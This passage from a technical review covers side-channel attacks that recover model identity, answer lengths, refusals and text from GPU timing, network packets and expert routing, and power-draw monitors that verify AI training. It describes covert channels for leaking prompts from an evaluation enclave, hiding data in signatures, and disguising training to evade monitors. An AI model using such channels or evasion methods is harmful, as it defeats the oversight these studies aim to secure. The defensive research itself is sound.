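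The signal comes from memory barriers, which make a GPU finish earlier memory operations before starting later ones. They occur whenever a program launches a kernel, a function that runs on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. On an H100, barriers in one partition slow a certain kind of memory read in the others. The delay averaged 0.7%, but it was steady enough for a spy in one partition to detect kernel launches in another by timing its own reads.

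GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launches about 19,000 kernels to answer one prompt, and their timing depends on the model's operations. The researchers recorded three-second traces of 20 public models at 5,000 readings a second, compared with Energon's seven. Their classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.3%, a measure that reflects both misses and false alarms. The traces also showed where prefill ended and decode began, because decode launches shorter kernels in quicker succession. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the spy could use the duration of the decode phase to work out GPT-Neo's exact token count 97.4% of the time.

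The attack therefore recovered which known model was running and how long its answers were, but no text. Like Energon, it identified the model from a fixed list and did not work out an unknown architecture. Recovering exact lengths requires the victim to process one request at a time. If several run together, the spy sees a set of lengths but can't match them to prompts. The attack also worked on an H200 but failed on the older A100 and A30, where kernel launches don't trigger these barriers.

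The attack was tested with confidential mode off, because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combines it with partitioning. A confidential virtual machine that occupies a whole GPU has no neighbors on the card, so this attack doesn't apply to it. But NVIDIA's documentation lists partitioned GPUs as an official confidential configuration and says it mitigates cache side channels. The study gives good reason to doubt that claim until somebody tests a partitioned GPU with confidential mode on.

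### A neighbor on the same processor core

Some models run on the ordinary processor. Recent Intel Xeon processors have a matrix-multiplication unit called AMX in each core, which they power down in stages when it is idle. One AMX instruction takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is powered on and 20,000 when it is in its deepest power-saving stage. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses this difference. The attacker's program runs on the same core and times one AMX instruction of its own. If the instruction runs fast, another program has just used the unit.

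This matters for models that do more work on some inputs than on others. The researchers tested several, including two transformers:

- The first had two subnetworks of different depths and sent each input to one of them. When the depths differed by at least eight layers, the spy always identified the right one. Accuracy fell to 82% at a difference of four layers and 46% at two, which is no better than guessing.
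- The second had 24 layers but stopped after the twelfth if it was already confident. Models tend to be more confident about text they were trained on, so an early stop suggests that a text was in the training data. The spy judged this correctly 81% of the time.

The second result exposes something the model owner may badly want to hide, especially in a copyright dispute, even though the weights stay secret. But both transformers were tiny, with a training set of 784 sentences, and many current models don't stop early.

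*GateBleed* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues) reports the same AMX delays inside an Intel SGX enclave, but gives no separate accuracy figures for attacking a model there. The attack does not involve a GPU, so GPU confidential mode does not apply. An outsider may struggle to run code on the victim's core, but the operator decides which programs share a core. Lenovo released a firmware update that removes the deepest sleep stages, but according to the team's conference slides, the attacks on AI models still work because three stages remain.

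### Another GPU in the same server

Renting a whole GPU keeps other customers off the card but not out of the rest of the server. Separate GPUs often reach the server's main memory through the same memory controller. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that a program on one GPU can detect another GPU's writes to main memory by timing reads of its own data.

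The delay depends on how many separate pages, or small blocks of memory, the victim writes to. At the same rate of 4 gigabytes per second, writes spread over a large area slowed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while writes that reused a small area had almost no effect. The server translates each address that a GPU uses into a physical location and keeps recent translations at hand. When there are too many to keep, it has to look some up in main memory, which delays everyone else. The delay disappeared when the researchers turned translation off and returned when they turned it back on.

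The researchers attacked language models that kept some of their weights in main memory to save space on the GPU. Such a model moves data constantly while it writes, so a longer disturbance indicates a longer answer. For five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the spy ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.998. These figures come from runs in which the researchers set the answer lengths and the spy could tell the requests apart, which it failed to do in three of nine runs. When a model could end its answers naturally, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

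Length sometimes reveals whether the model refused a request, because refusals are often short. The spy detected refusals with 95.5% accuracy for the smallest Qwen model. For a larger Qwen model, its accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and it failed in a third. It could not reliably detect Llama's refusals. Mistral answered forbidden requests at full length, so the spy had nothing to detect. Even this crude signal could matter in a safety evaluation like Google's pilot, where the share of refusals may be close to the final score.

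This attack recovered activity, answer length and some refusals, but not text or model architecture. It also works against only a narrow range of systems. A production setup built on vLLM, which moved data to main memory in short bursts, leaked nothing detectable in four configurations.

Song and colleagues report no test of their attack in confidential mode, and that mode might weaken it. They got no signal from transfers that passed through an intermediate buffer, and Hopper's confidential mode sends all its data through one. Any such protection would be accidental and could disappear on Blackwell systems that encrypt the link directly.

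### When the program inside wants to leak

Both GPU studies also measured how fast two cooperating programs could communicate through these delays. This matters for Google's pilot, where the evaluators had to accept code they could not read. That code could send the evaluators' prompts to a cooperating program elsewhere on the machine by launching kernels or moving data in a pattern. A list of approved functions would not prevent this, because ordinary AI programs constantly launch kernels and move data.

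Gu, Levine and colleagues reached 1.57 kilobits per second between partitions, and Song and colleagues reached 20 bits per second between GPUs with almost no errors. A 512-token prompt is roughly 9,000 bits and would take about six seconds to send on the faster channel and under eight minutes on the slower one. The 300 megabytes of weights in the small transformer described earlier would take almost 18 days and nearly four years, respectively. A 256-bit key to those weights would take at most 13 seconds on either channel. Neither team tested its channel in confidential mode.

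### An observer on the network

Chatbots usually stream text as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not each packet's size or arrival time. Ordinary decoding produces one token per step, so the pace is fairly even. Many services now use speculative decoding, which makes the pace depend on the text.

In speculative decoding, a helper model that needs little compute predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step and keeps the correct ones. A step therefore yields several tokens when the predictions are good and only one when they are bad. In an answer about heart disease, the helper will easily predict "breath" after "shortness of" but may miss the name of an unusual drug. The number of tokens per step over a whole answer shows which passages were predictable.

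In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognize medical questions from this pattern. They sent 50 known prompts to a model up to 30 times each, trained a classifier on the resulting traces and tested it on new answers to the same prompts. The four schemes differ in where the guesses come from. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.

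| Scheme | Source of the guesses | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A database of earlier conversations | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller language model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Word sequences from the model's own output | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | The main model's internal features | 77.6% | 24% |
| Random guess | | 2% | 2% |

The EAGLE result is the most realistic, because the researchers intercepted traffic from a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away. Most of the information came from packet sizes, which reflect the number of tokens in each packet. Arrival times were a much weaker signal, and using them alone gave an accuracy of 14.4% on the same server and 6.4% in a simulation of heavy load.

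A real eavesdropper would rarely know the exact questions in advance. When Wei and colleagues reworded the test questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for LADE and BiLD. These rates are still well above chance, and an eavesdropper may want only a rough idea of someone's illness.

The researchers did not use confidential mode, but it wouldn't have helped, because the eavesdropper sees the packets after they leave the enclave. The attack reveals information about the user's data but not about the architecture. REST also leaks data to its own users. Any words that arrive together as a correct guess must be in its database, so a curious user can extract other people's conversations. The researchers recovered about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours.

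Commercial services also leak information. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the abstracts of two other studies. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* found that an eavesdropper could tell specific messages apart or infer the user's language on ChatGPT and Claude. *Whisper Leak* used packet sizes and timing to classify the topics of conversations with 28 models. For many of the models, it identified 5 to 20% of the conversations on a sensitive topic such as money laundering, with no false alarms.

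### Why mixture-of-experts models can expose text

In a conventional transformer, every token passes through the same weights. Mixture-of-experts models, like the one Fu and colleagues attacked, reduce computation by sending each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. A small component called the router chooses the experts based on the token and its context, so the parts of memory the chip reads depend on the text.

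A record of these choices holds a surprising amount of information. The open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 such layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each. There are 35,960 ways to do this, so one layer's choice can carry up to

log₂(35,960) ≈ 15.1 bits

and all 24 layers up to about 363 bits. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits. In practice, the layers' choices overlap and some are much more common than others, but there is still plenty of room for the record to identify the token.

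Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder on 100 million tokens of web text paired with the model's expert choices. Given only the choices for a new 32-token passage, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens. A simpler decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%, so context accounted for much of the gain.

They assumed that the attacker already had the complete record for every token in all 24 layers and a similar model to train on. They did not measure any side channel or test how well the decoder works with some layers missing. Their result shows how much harm an attacker could do with the record, but not how easily one could obtain it.

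In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) tackled that other half of the problem on a processor and on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a card that predates confidential mode. Prefill handles the prompt's tokens together, so the spy learns only how many went to each expert. The spy can still infer something about the subject from these counts, because the load on 353 of the model's 1,664 experts differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about hemophilia. During decode, the spy can see which experts produced each token.

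MoEcho, by Ding and colleagues, reports 99.8% success at inferring private details from synthetic health records and 92.8% at reconstructing answers. Its attacks assume much closer access than a network eavesdropper has. On the CPU, the attacker shared a core and a software library with the victim. On the GPU, the attacker shared the card and the library, and one of the two methods also read the performance counters. Confidential mode disables those counters, and giving the victim a whole GPU would keep the attacker off it. The attacks are therefore a serious problem for shared machines but only indirect evidence about a properly configured enclave.

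The operator may have an easier way to record which experts a model uses. Large mixture-of-experts models often spread their experts over many GPUs, and Nuriyev and Kulp point out that an observer might then only need to see which GPU is busy. Encrypting traffic between the GPUs would hide the data but probably not the activity. Fu and colleagues' power experiment, which inferred a user's age from expert use, suggests that even a coarse sensor can pick up some of this activity. Nobody has yet combined such a physical measurement with Nuriyev and Kulp's decoder, but an operator could plausibly read prompts this way while every weight stays encrypted in memory.

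### What it costs to hide the timing

Giving each customer exclusive use of a machine is the simplest defense against timing attacks by other customers. This wastes little capacity when a model is large enough to fill the machine, but a lot when the model is small. GPT-Neo 1.3B needs about 2.6 of an H100's 80 gigabytes for its weights, and a provider that could have put seven such customers on one card would need seven cards. Exclusive use also doesn't stop the operator or someone watching the network from measuring timing.

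Partitioning adds less overhead but works only if it separates the resource that leaks. Splitting the GPU's cache didn't stop the barriers from crossing between customers, but putting customers on different memory controllers almost eliminated the signal between GPUs. The other defenses make the victim's work or traffic look more uniform.

| Defense | Effect | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX permanently awake | Removes the delay that the spy measures | Up to 12% more power | Kalyanapu and colleagues |
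| Reset AMX whenever a core switches programs | Hides earlier use from the next program | Under 2% at fewer than 10 switches a second; 11.6% more power and 30% slower at about 1,000 | Kalyanapu and colleagues |
| Use separate memory controllers | Cuts the delay from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds | Restricts where customers can go; not measured | Song and colleagues |
| Always write to 256 megabytes of main memory | Cuts the spy's accuracy from 96% to 47%, about chance | Extra memory traffic; not measured | Song and colleagues |
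| Add up to 48 random bytes to each packet | Cuts accuracy against REST from 100% to 27%, and against LADE and BiLD to nearly 2% | 5 to 8 times as much data | Wei and colleagues |
| Pad every packet to 1,024 bytes | Cuts accuracy to 2%, the same as guessing | 230 times as much data | Wei and colleagues |
| Send text only every 20 steps | Cuts accuracy from 100% to 52% for REST and from 65% to 9% for LADE | Text appears in delayed chunks | Wei and colleagues |

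The 230-fold increase overstates the burden of padding because it is calculated from only the few bytes of text in each packet, leaving out the other data that packets already carry. An answer that takes 500 steps would grow to about half a megabyte, roughly the size of a photograph, which seems acceptable for a medical or legal service.

Padding still leaves the number and timing of the packets visible. Fixed-rate output would also hide the pace by releasing the same amount of text at regular intervals, however fast the model produces it. Wei and colleagues suggest a similar approach, splitting up the tokens from each step and holding back the extras, but they don't test it. If a model averages three tokens per step and the server releases only one, the user waits three times as long and loses the benefit of speculative decoding. At a faster rate, the server would sometimes run out of text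 and have to send dummy packets. The total length would remain visible unless every answer were padded to the same duration.

Timing leaks are easier to prevent in an evaluation because nobody is waiting for the words to appear. The enclave in a test like Google's could hold all the answers until the end and release them in one padded file. This would defeat an eavesdropper on the network, though an operator who can measure the GPU's power or radio emissions might still see the individual steps.

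Hiding the choice of experts takes much more computation. The model could run every expert for every token and discard the results it doesn't need. Kalyanapu and colleagues estimate that this would take up to eight times as long for a model that normally uses 2 of 16 experts. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the main model in MoEcho, uses 6 of 64, so running them all would increase the experts' work more than tenfold. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest less demanding measures, such as adding dummy work or periodically renumbering the experts, but they have not measured how well these work or how much overhead they add. Random errors in the record made their decoder less accurate but did not stop it from working.

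The model owner has little reason to adopt most of these defenses, because none of the attacks copies the weights. The data owner has the most to lose but can't add padding to someone else's server. Attestation could let a data owner who can read the enclave program's source code confirm, before sending a prompt, that the program pads its output.

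## Telling training from inference by power draw

A verifier can use some of the same signals that worry a model owner. Proposed agreements on AI often restrict large training runs but not inference. Until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. To enforce such a rule, a verifier has to know what kind of work a chip is doing, but does not need to see the weights or the prompts.

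Attestation could show whether a GPU is training a model or running inference, but the operator under inspection might forge the report. The operator might also falsify the GPU's own sensor readings, because they reach the verifier through software the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending the GPU a challenge that it can complete only by working through its own memory, but the challenge still runs on the operator's hardware.

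If a meter is clamped around the power cable, the operator cannot simply send false power readings, but can still change the work the chip does. The verifier has to guard the meter and make sure it covers every path that carries current to the chip.

### Why a weight update stands out

Training repeats three steps. The forward pass runs a batch of text through the model. The backward pass computes how each weight contributed to the error. The optimizer then updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

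The update does far less arithmetic per weight than the forward and backward passes. With a batch of eight texts of 512 tokens each, an ordinary model uses each weight in about 4,096 multiply-and-add steps in the forward pass and twice as many in the backward pass. The update needs only a few operations per weight, but it has to fetch every weight and its correction from memory and write the result back. The arithmetic units are idle for most of this time, so the chip briefly draws much less current.

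In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) looked for this pattern from outside the chip. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and Fourier transforms. They recorded each workload ten times, which gave 930 traces.

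The classifier first detects whether the GPU is running AI, then classifies the AI work as training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models left out of its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The probe detects only changes faster than about 34 cycles a second, so it cannot measure average power. The classifier also ignores the size of the signal, so it relies on the rhythm of the work rather than the overall load. That rhythm is fairly slow, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a verifier could use a much slower recorder.

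Two features of the experiment made the task easier. Every training trace contained at least one complete update, whereas a large model may go more than five seconds between updates. The inference recordings also covered only prefill. A chatbot spends much of its time in decode, which is limited by memory, like the update, so a classifier might confuse the two.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) later refitted the classifier to the same 930 traces and tested it on new recordings of a much smaller model. The classifier mislabeled none of the decode and 2.4% of the prefill as training.

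### Using the GPU's own readings

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) had already tried the same task without a probe. They sampled nine readings from NVIDIA's driver once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their 1,404 runs covered nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200, and servers with up to eight GPUs. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy over 30-second windows.

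When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU types and tested it on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99% for undisguised workloads. This is the best evidence that a detector can work on hardware it was not trained on. The variety of training hardware was necessary, because classifiers trained on a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-center GPUs.

The classifier also needs to track the readings over time. On one H100, Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic 286 non-training workloads did per byte fetched from memory. The ratio fell within the training range for 101 of them, so a classifier using only this ratio would mistake about a third of them for training.

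An accuracy of 98% can still produce many false alarms. The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that contained no training. An hour contains 120 separate 30-second windows, so at that rate a GPU doing no training would trigger three or four false flags per hour. A verifier watching thousands of GPUs would have to combine results from many windows before acting.

The larger difficulty is trusting the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot alter them, which would require a protected route from the sensor, a signed channel to the verifier and attested monitoring software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) notes that tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

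An outside meter could at least cross-check the GPU's own power readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared one desktop GPU's readings with those of a smart plug at the wall. During ordinary work, each additional watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the plug. The plug also detected work on the computer's CPU, which the GPU's sensors missed.

Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving because it never reads weights or training data, but that overstates the protection. Whoever receives the classifier's raw inputs may be able to identify the model or learn about its users, even though the classifier doesn't need that information. Chaudhuri and colleagues told known models apart using power and temperature readings from the same source, and Fu and colleagues inferred a user's age from power alone.

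### Comparing a GPU with its declaration

A classifier can fail on legitimate work that was missing from its training data. Gargiulo and Kulp also trained a version of their classifier with examples of disguised training, to make it harder to fool. When Kimpson refitted that version and applied it to the new recordings, it labeled all the prefill as training.

Kimpson tested an alternative that needs no examples of training. The operator declares what the GPU will run, and the verifier records the current while the GPU does that work. A monitor later compares the live current with these reference recordings and flags any mismatch.

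The experiment again used a current probe on one H200 and produced 23.4 hours of recordings over several days. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million parameters, about the size of the small transformer in the earlier examples. The declared workloads were prefill, decode and idling.

The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the reference data at random. If only a few splits separate a five-second window from the rest, that window is unusual and gets a high score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score exceeded by 5% of windows in separate recordings of declared work. A new window starts every second, and the monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

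The test-day recordings included 192 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson excluded four that the recording had cut short, and the monitor detected the other 188. An alarm was already active when 47 of these began, but Kimpson counted them as detected because the monitor flagged little of the time between episodes. Among the episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3.0 seconds.

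The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for about 8.4 of those hours, including when the alarm came. Only 28 minutes were decode and none were prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but in so short a period the true rate could still be up to about six an hour. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often a busy inference server would set off the monitor.

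The signature also changes somewhat from day to day. In a separate test, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of decode recorded on one day. It wrongly flagged 29% of the decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. The main detector, whose reference covered several days, flagged only 0.6% of decode on the test day. A verifier should therefore record its reference over several sessions.

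The number of declared workloads may also become a problem. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the detector flagged every prefill window, so the reference has to include a recording of each declared workload. A commercial service runs many models under changing traffic, and nobody has tested how large its reference would need to be.

### What an alarm means, and what silence means

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means that the current does not look like the declared work, not necessarily that the GPU is training. When the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time, and the programs' scores fell in the same range as those for training. The monitor also flagged a run that went through every step of training but discarded the updates, so the model never changed.

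Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration. The verifier must then find the cause by other means, and the false-alarm rate determines how often it does this needlessly.

A lack of alarms is harder to interpret. A verifier would quickly notice some faults. When the reference contained only decode, for example, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. In another test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that the detector learned from but included it in those that set the threshold. Idling then looked highly unusual and pushed the threshold up. The monitor missed all 188 training episodes, but because it also raised no alarm on declared decode or idling, a verifier looking only at the alarms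 would have thought it was working perfectly.

To catch such a fault, the verifier can run some known training and check whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But passing this test shows only that the monitor can detect similar work. Ordinary training differs clearly from declared inference, so a monitor that detects it may still miss work that looks more like inference.

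Operators can lower detection by disguising their work or contaminating the reference recordings. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised training when that kind of disguise was new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp detected 48% to 88% in their hardest case, and at least 98% after adding a rule that checks for the brief drop in current during a weight update. Their disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. But the researchers designed these disguises themselves, and a state with its own specialists might find better ones.

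While making the reference recordings, inspectors must be sure that the GPU is running only the declared work, which is what the monitor is supposed to establish later. Kimpson points to the same difficulty in checking nuclear warheads against a template, where inspectors must first show that the template is genuine. But supervising a short recording session is easier than supervising a machine all year.

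### How much work the same energy can hide

An agreement may also limit the amount of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham asked how much undeclared work an operator could do without the total energy looking suspicious. Energy and computation are related by

energy = (energy per operation × number of operations) + overhead

The verifier can measure the energy but not the other three quantities. Energy per operation varies with the number format, the clock speed and the values being multiplied. On an NVIDIA A100, the same type of 16-bit calculation took between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule per operation. If the declared work could legitimately have used the higher figure but actually used the lower one, the difference could power other work.

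The chip must also have time for that work. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. With the measured values, the hidden work that the meter cannot exclude is at most the smaller of

2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the limit set by energy, which grows with h because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy that work should use. The second is the limit set by the remaining time, and it contains a 2 because the A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits are equal, at 1.16, when h is about 0.42. In this worst case, the meter cannot exclude hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the whole period at the declared precision.

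The upper bound of 1.16 assumes that every uncertain quantity favors the operator at once. When the researchers ran pairs of honest and cheating workloads that used equal energy, the cheating runs hid up to 41% of the machine's capacity. The true limit therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 is far too much to allow under a strict cap on computation.

More information narrows the gap. Each row below keeps the conditions above it.

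| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden workload, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as two transformer blocks that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The GPU stayed loaded throughout, which narrows the possible overhead | 0.059 |

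The last figure holds only if the verifier knows the clock speed, which no verifier can yet observe in a way that the operator cannot falsify. Without the clock speed, re-running the work leaves the bound at about 1. The third row depends on what the hidden work is, which the verifier cannot check. The measurements also came from the GPU's own energy counter. A meter on the supply would include losses in power conversion and cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

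Kimpson and colleagues used only total energy, not how power changed over time, so their result is compatible with the high detection rates of the other studies. How the current varies over time can show what kind of work is running even when total energy is a poor indicator of how much work is running.

### From one GPU to a data center

Nobody has published a test of an external probe on more than one GPU. Fitting a probe to every chip in a large data center would take thousands of them, and the verifier would have to protect each one. A meter on the power supply to a rack or building would be simpler, but it would record the combined power of many machines.

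Large training runs draw power in a regular cycle that should still be detectable after this mixing. The GPUs all compute at the same time, then exchange results, and repeat the cycle about once a second. Their power draw falls by about 30% during the exchange. Because the power draw of N GPUs working in step rises and falls together, their combined swing is N times as large as one GPU's. Unrelated fluctuations partly cancel, so they grow only with √N. With 10,000 GPUs, the combined swing grows by a factor of 10,000 and the unrelated fluctuations by a factor of 100.

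On a single A100, which has no other GPUs to wait for, the training cycle changed power by only about 0.4%. The useful signal therefore depends on where power is measured. An observer with a probe on one chip can look for the weight update, while one with a meter on the building can look for the pause when the chips exchange results.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the second method on simulated power traces. The cycle speeds up and slows down during a run, for example when one GPU overheats and the others wait for it. Their program splits five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in every piece. It then finds the strongest sequence of frequencies that changes gradually from one piece to the next.

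The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods. A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the cycle was steady but only 23% when it drifted substantially. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, provided each reading averages power over no more than half a second, so a verifier could use a much simpler instrument than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe.

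A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three alarms a day at a facility that followed the rules. The researchers therefore combined the results over time and reduced the target to one false alarm per thousand day-long runs. At that target, the most effective disguise they found escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs. In a small experiment, training with that disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

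These figures depend on how realistic the simulation is. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but they had no power traces from a real multi-GPU facility. They designed the inference part themselves and did not check it against recordings. Real inference may be more regular than they assumed. Servers that only run prefill, or that process a large batch of stored requests, can produce a cycle like training's. A building-level alarm therefore indicates a regular cycle, and the verifier has to find its cause.

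Some data centers also smooth their power use to protect the grid, which weakens the cycle before it reaches an outside meter and can hide it. The verifier would then need a meter between the smoothing equipment and the chips. If the agreement permits small training runs, the program will also detect those, and it cannot measure their size.

Meters inside declared facilities cannot detect undeclared ones. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers searching electricity records for undeclared facilities, since even 16 H100 GPUs with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 American homes.

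### No test of one model against another

None of these studies tested whether power draw can distinguish one model from another. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had to give the same answer for all 17 models, and Rahman and Tajdari's detects only whether the GPU is training. Kimpson used a single model, so it is unclear whether the monitor would detect an operator replacing the declared model with another of similar size. A verifier cannot yet rely on any of these methods to confirm that a particular approved model is running.

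The lack of a test should give a model owner little reassurance, because the magnetic attack from 2022 recovered architectures with a sensor beside the GPU's power cable, where a verifier would clamp a probe. Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, so other researchers could check how much the recordings reveal about each model. Until someone does, the owner has good reason to treat the raw trace as confidential and to ask that the verifier receive only a verdict.

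## Keeping raw traces inside an enclave and releasing only a verdict

Gargiulo and Kulp, like Rahman and Tajdari, describe the GPU's own telemetry as privacy-preserving, although the attacks they cite recovered model architectures, weights and users' text from physical signals.

Withholding raw traces from a verifier protects trade secrets and could also keep monitoring from speeding up an AI race. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that leaks from monitoring could have this effect by revealing developers' breakthroughs to each other, and that even the fear of leaks might make developers hurry.

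### Recording less

The simplest precaution is to take fewer readings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier still worked well with one reading in 256, or about 38,000 a second. That is more than 5,000 times Energon's rate of seven a second, and it would still give 38 readings of a layer lasting one millisecond. Nearly all of the signal's power lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so slowing the recorder to 38,000 readings a second removes little that the verifier needs and probably little that a spy would want.

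Sampling much more slowly may not help either. Rahman and Tajdari detected training with one reading a second, but Energon needed only seven readings to tell known models apart. Nobody has yet shown a sampling rate that reveals training without also revealing which model it is.

The verifier could also receive a summary of each recording. Kimpson's monitor reduces every five-second window to 25 numbers, or 800 bits at 32 bits each. These numbers describe the signal's shape but not its size, which probably helps the model owner, since Energon seems to have relied on overall load. But Kimpson adapted them from Gargiulo and Kulp's list of features, which includes how often the load repeats. That depends on how long the model takes to process a batch, and so partly on the model's size. Neither paper reports whether the summaries can identify a model. This would be easy to test with Gargiulo and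 Kulp's published recordings of 17 models.

### Adding up encrypted readings

Some rules concern only totals, and a verifier can learn a total without seeing the numbers behind it. McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, use this idea to show chip designers how customers use their GPUs. The system relies on Paillier encryption, which has the property that

Enc(a) · Enc(b) = Enc(a + b)

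Anyone can multiply two encrypted numbers to get an encrypted sum, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

In a system tested by McDougall and colleagues, software on each customer's machine occasionally measures a kernel and sorts the results into a histogram with 128 bins. It encrypts the histogram and sends it over Tor, a network that hides the sender's address. A separate server adds up the histograms without being able to read them, and the chip designer decrypts the totals. McDougall and colleagues ran programs for 400 hours on 32 GPUs and simulated a fleet of 100,000. The average slowdown was 0.045%, and the simulated system covered more than 99% of applications within eight hours.

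Penrose suits people who have no reason to lie. It assumes that both servers follow the rules and do not collude. If the adding server passed on a single customer's histogram, the chip designer could decrypt it. An operator under inspection could encrypt false numbers. A violation could also be too small to notice in a large total. If 1,000 GPUs trained a forbidden model in a fleet of 100,000, the total would change by about 1%.

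Encrypted sums might still help verify a cap on the total amount of training. Each GPU's monitor could encrypt a 1 for every hour it detected training and a 0 for every other hour. From the sum, the verifier would learn how many GPU-hours went into training, but not which GPUs did it. This works only if each monitor encrypts the correct value, which encryption alone cannot ensure.

### From sensor to verdict

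An enclave could do the analysis close to the GPU and release only the result. Existing proposals describe different parts of such a system. Put together, the parts would work as follows:

1. The sensor generates its own signing key, and the verifier records the public half in a registry. O'Gara and colleagues describe this for meters inside an AI chip. The sensor signs each block of readings with the time and a running number, so the operator cannot alter the readings or replay an old recording.
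2. The enclave creates an encryption key when it starts and includes the public half in its attestation report, as in the design by Trask and colleagues. The sensor, or a small computer attached to it, checks the report. It sends encrypted readings only if every measurement matches the approved software.
3. The enclave runs an analysis program that both sides have approved. The operator checks that the program can release nothing except the verdict, and the verifier checks that it really tests the incoming readings.
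4. The enclave signs the verdict, together with the time and the GPU's identity, and sends it to the verifier.
5. The enclave deletes the recording.

The sensor's signature proves which device took the readings, but not which cable it was clamped around. O'Gara and colleagues note more generally that a sound cryptographic module still gives untrustworthy output if someone corrupts its input. The verifier would therefore need seals on the clamp and occasional inspections of the wiring.

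The signature on the verdict can leak more than the verdict. In ECDSA, a dishonest program could hide data in the secret number used to create each signature, and a verifier who knew the signing key could recover it. The signature on a one-bit verdict could then carry about 256 more bits. A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message would close this channel.

Deleting raw traces protects the model owner but destroys the evidence needed to investigate an alarm. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for a data center's network traffic. The operator keeps the data and gives the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints that would no longer match if the operator changed the data. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure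 facility, which checks the data without showing them to the verifier. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

The same method could work for power traces. The operator would have to store a lot of data, but could store less by keeping only the minutes around each alarm and a random sample of the rest.

### How much a one-bit verdict can carry

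Kimpson's recorder took 199,808 readings a second at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. A five-second window therefore contains

5 × 199,808 × 2 = 1,998,080 bytes

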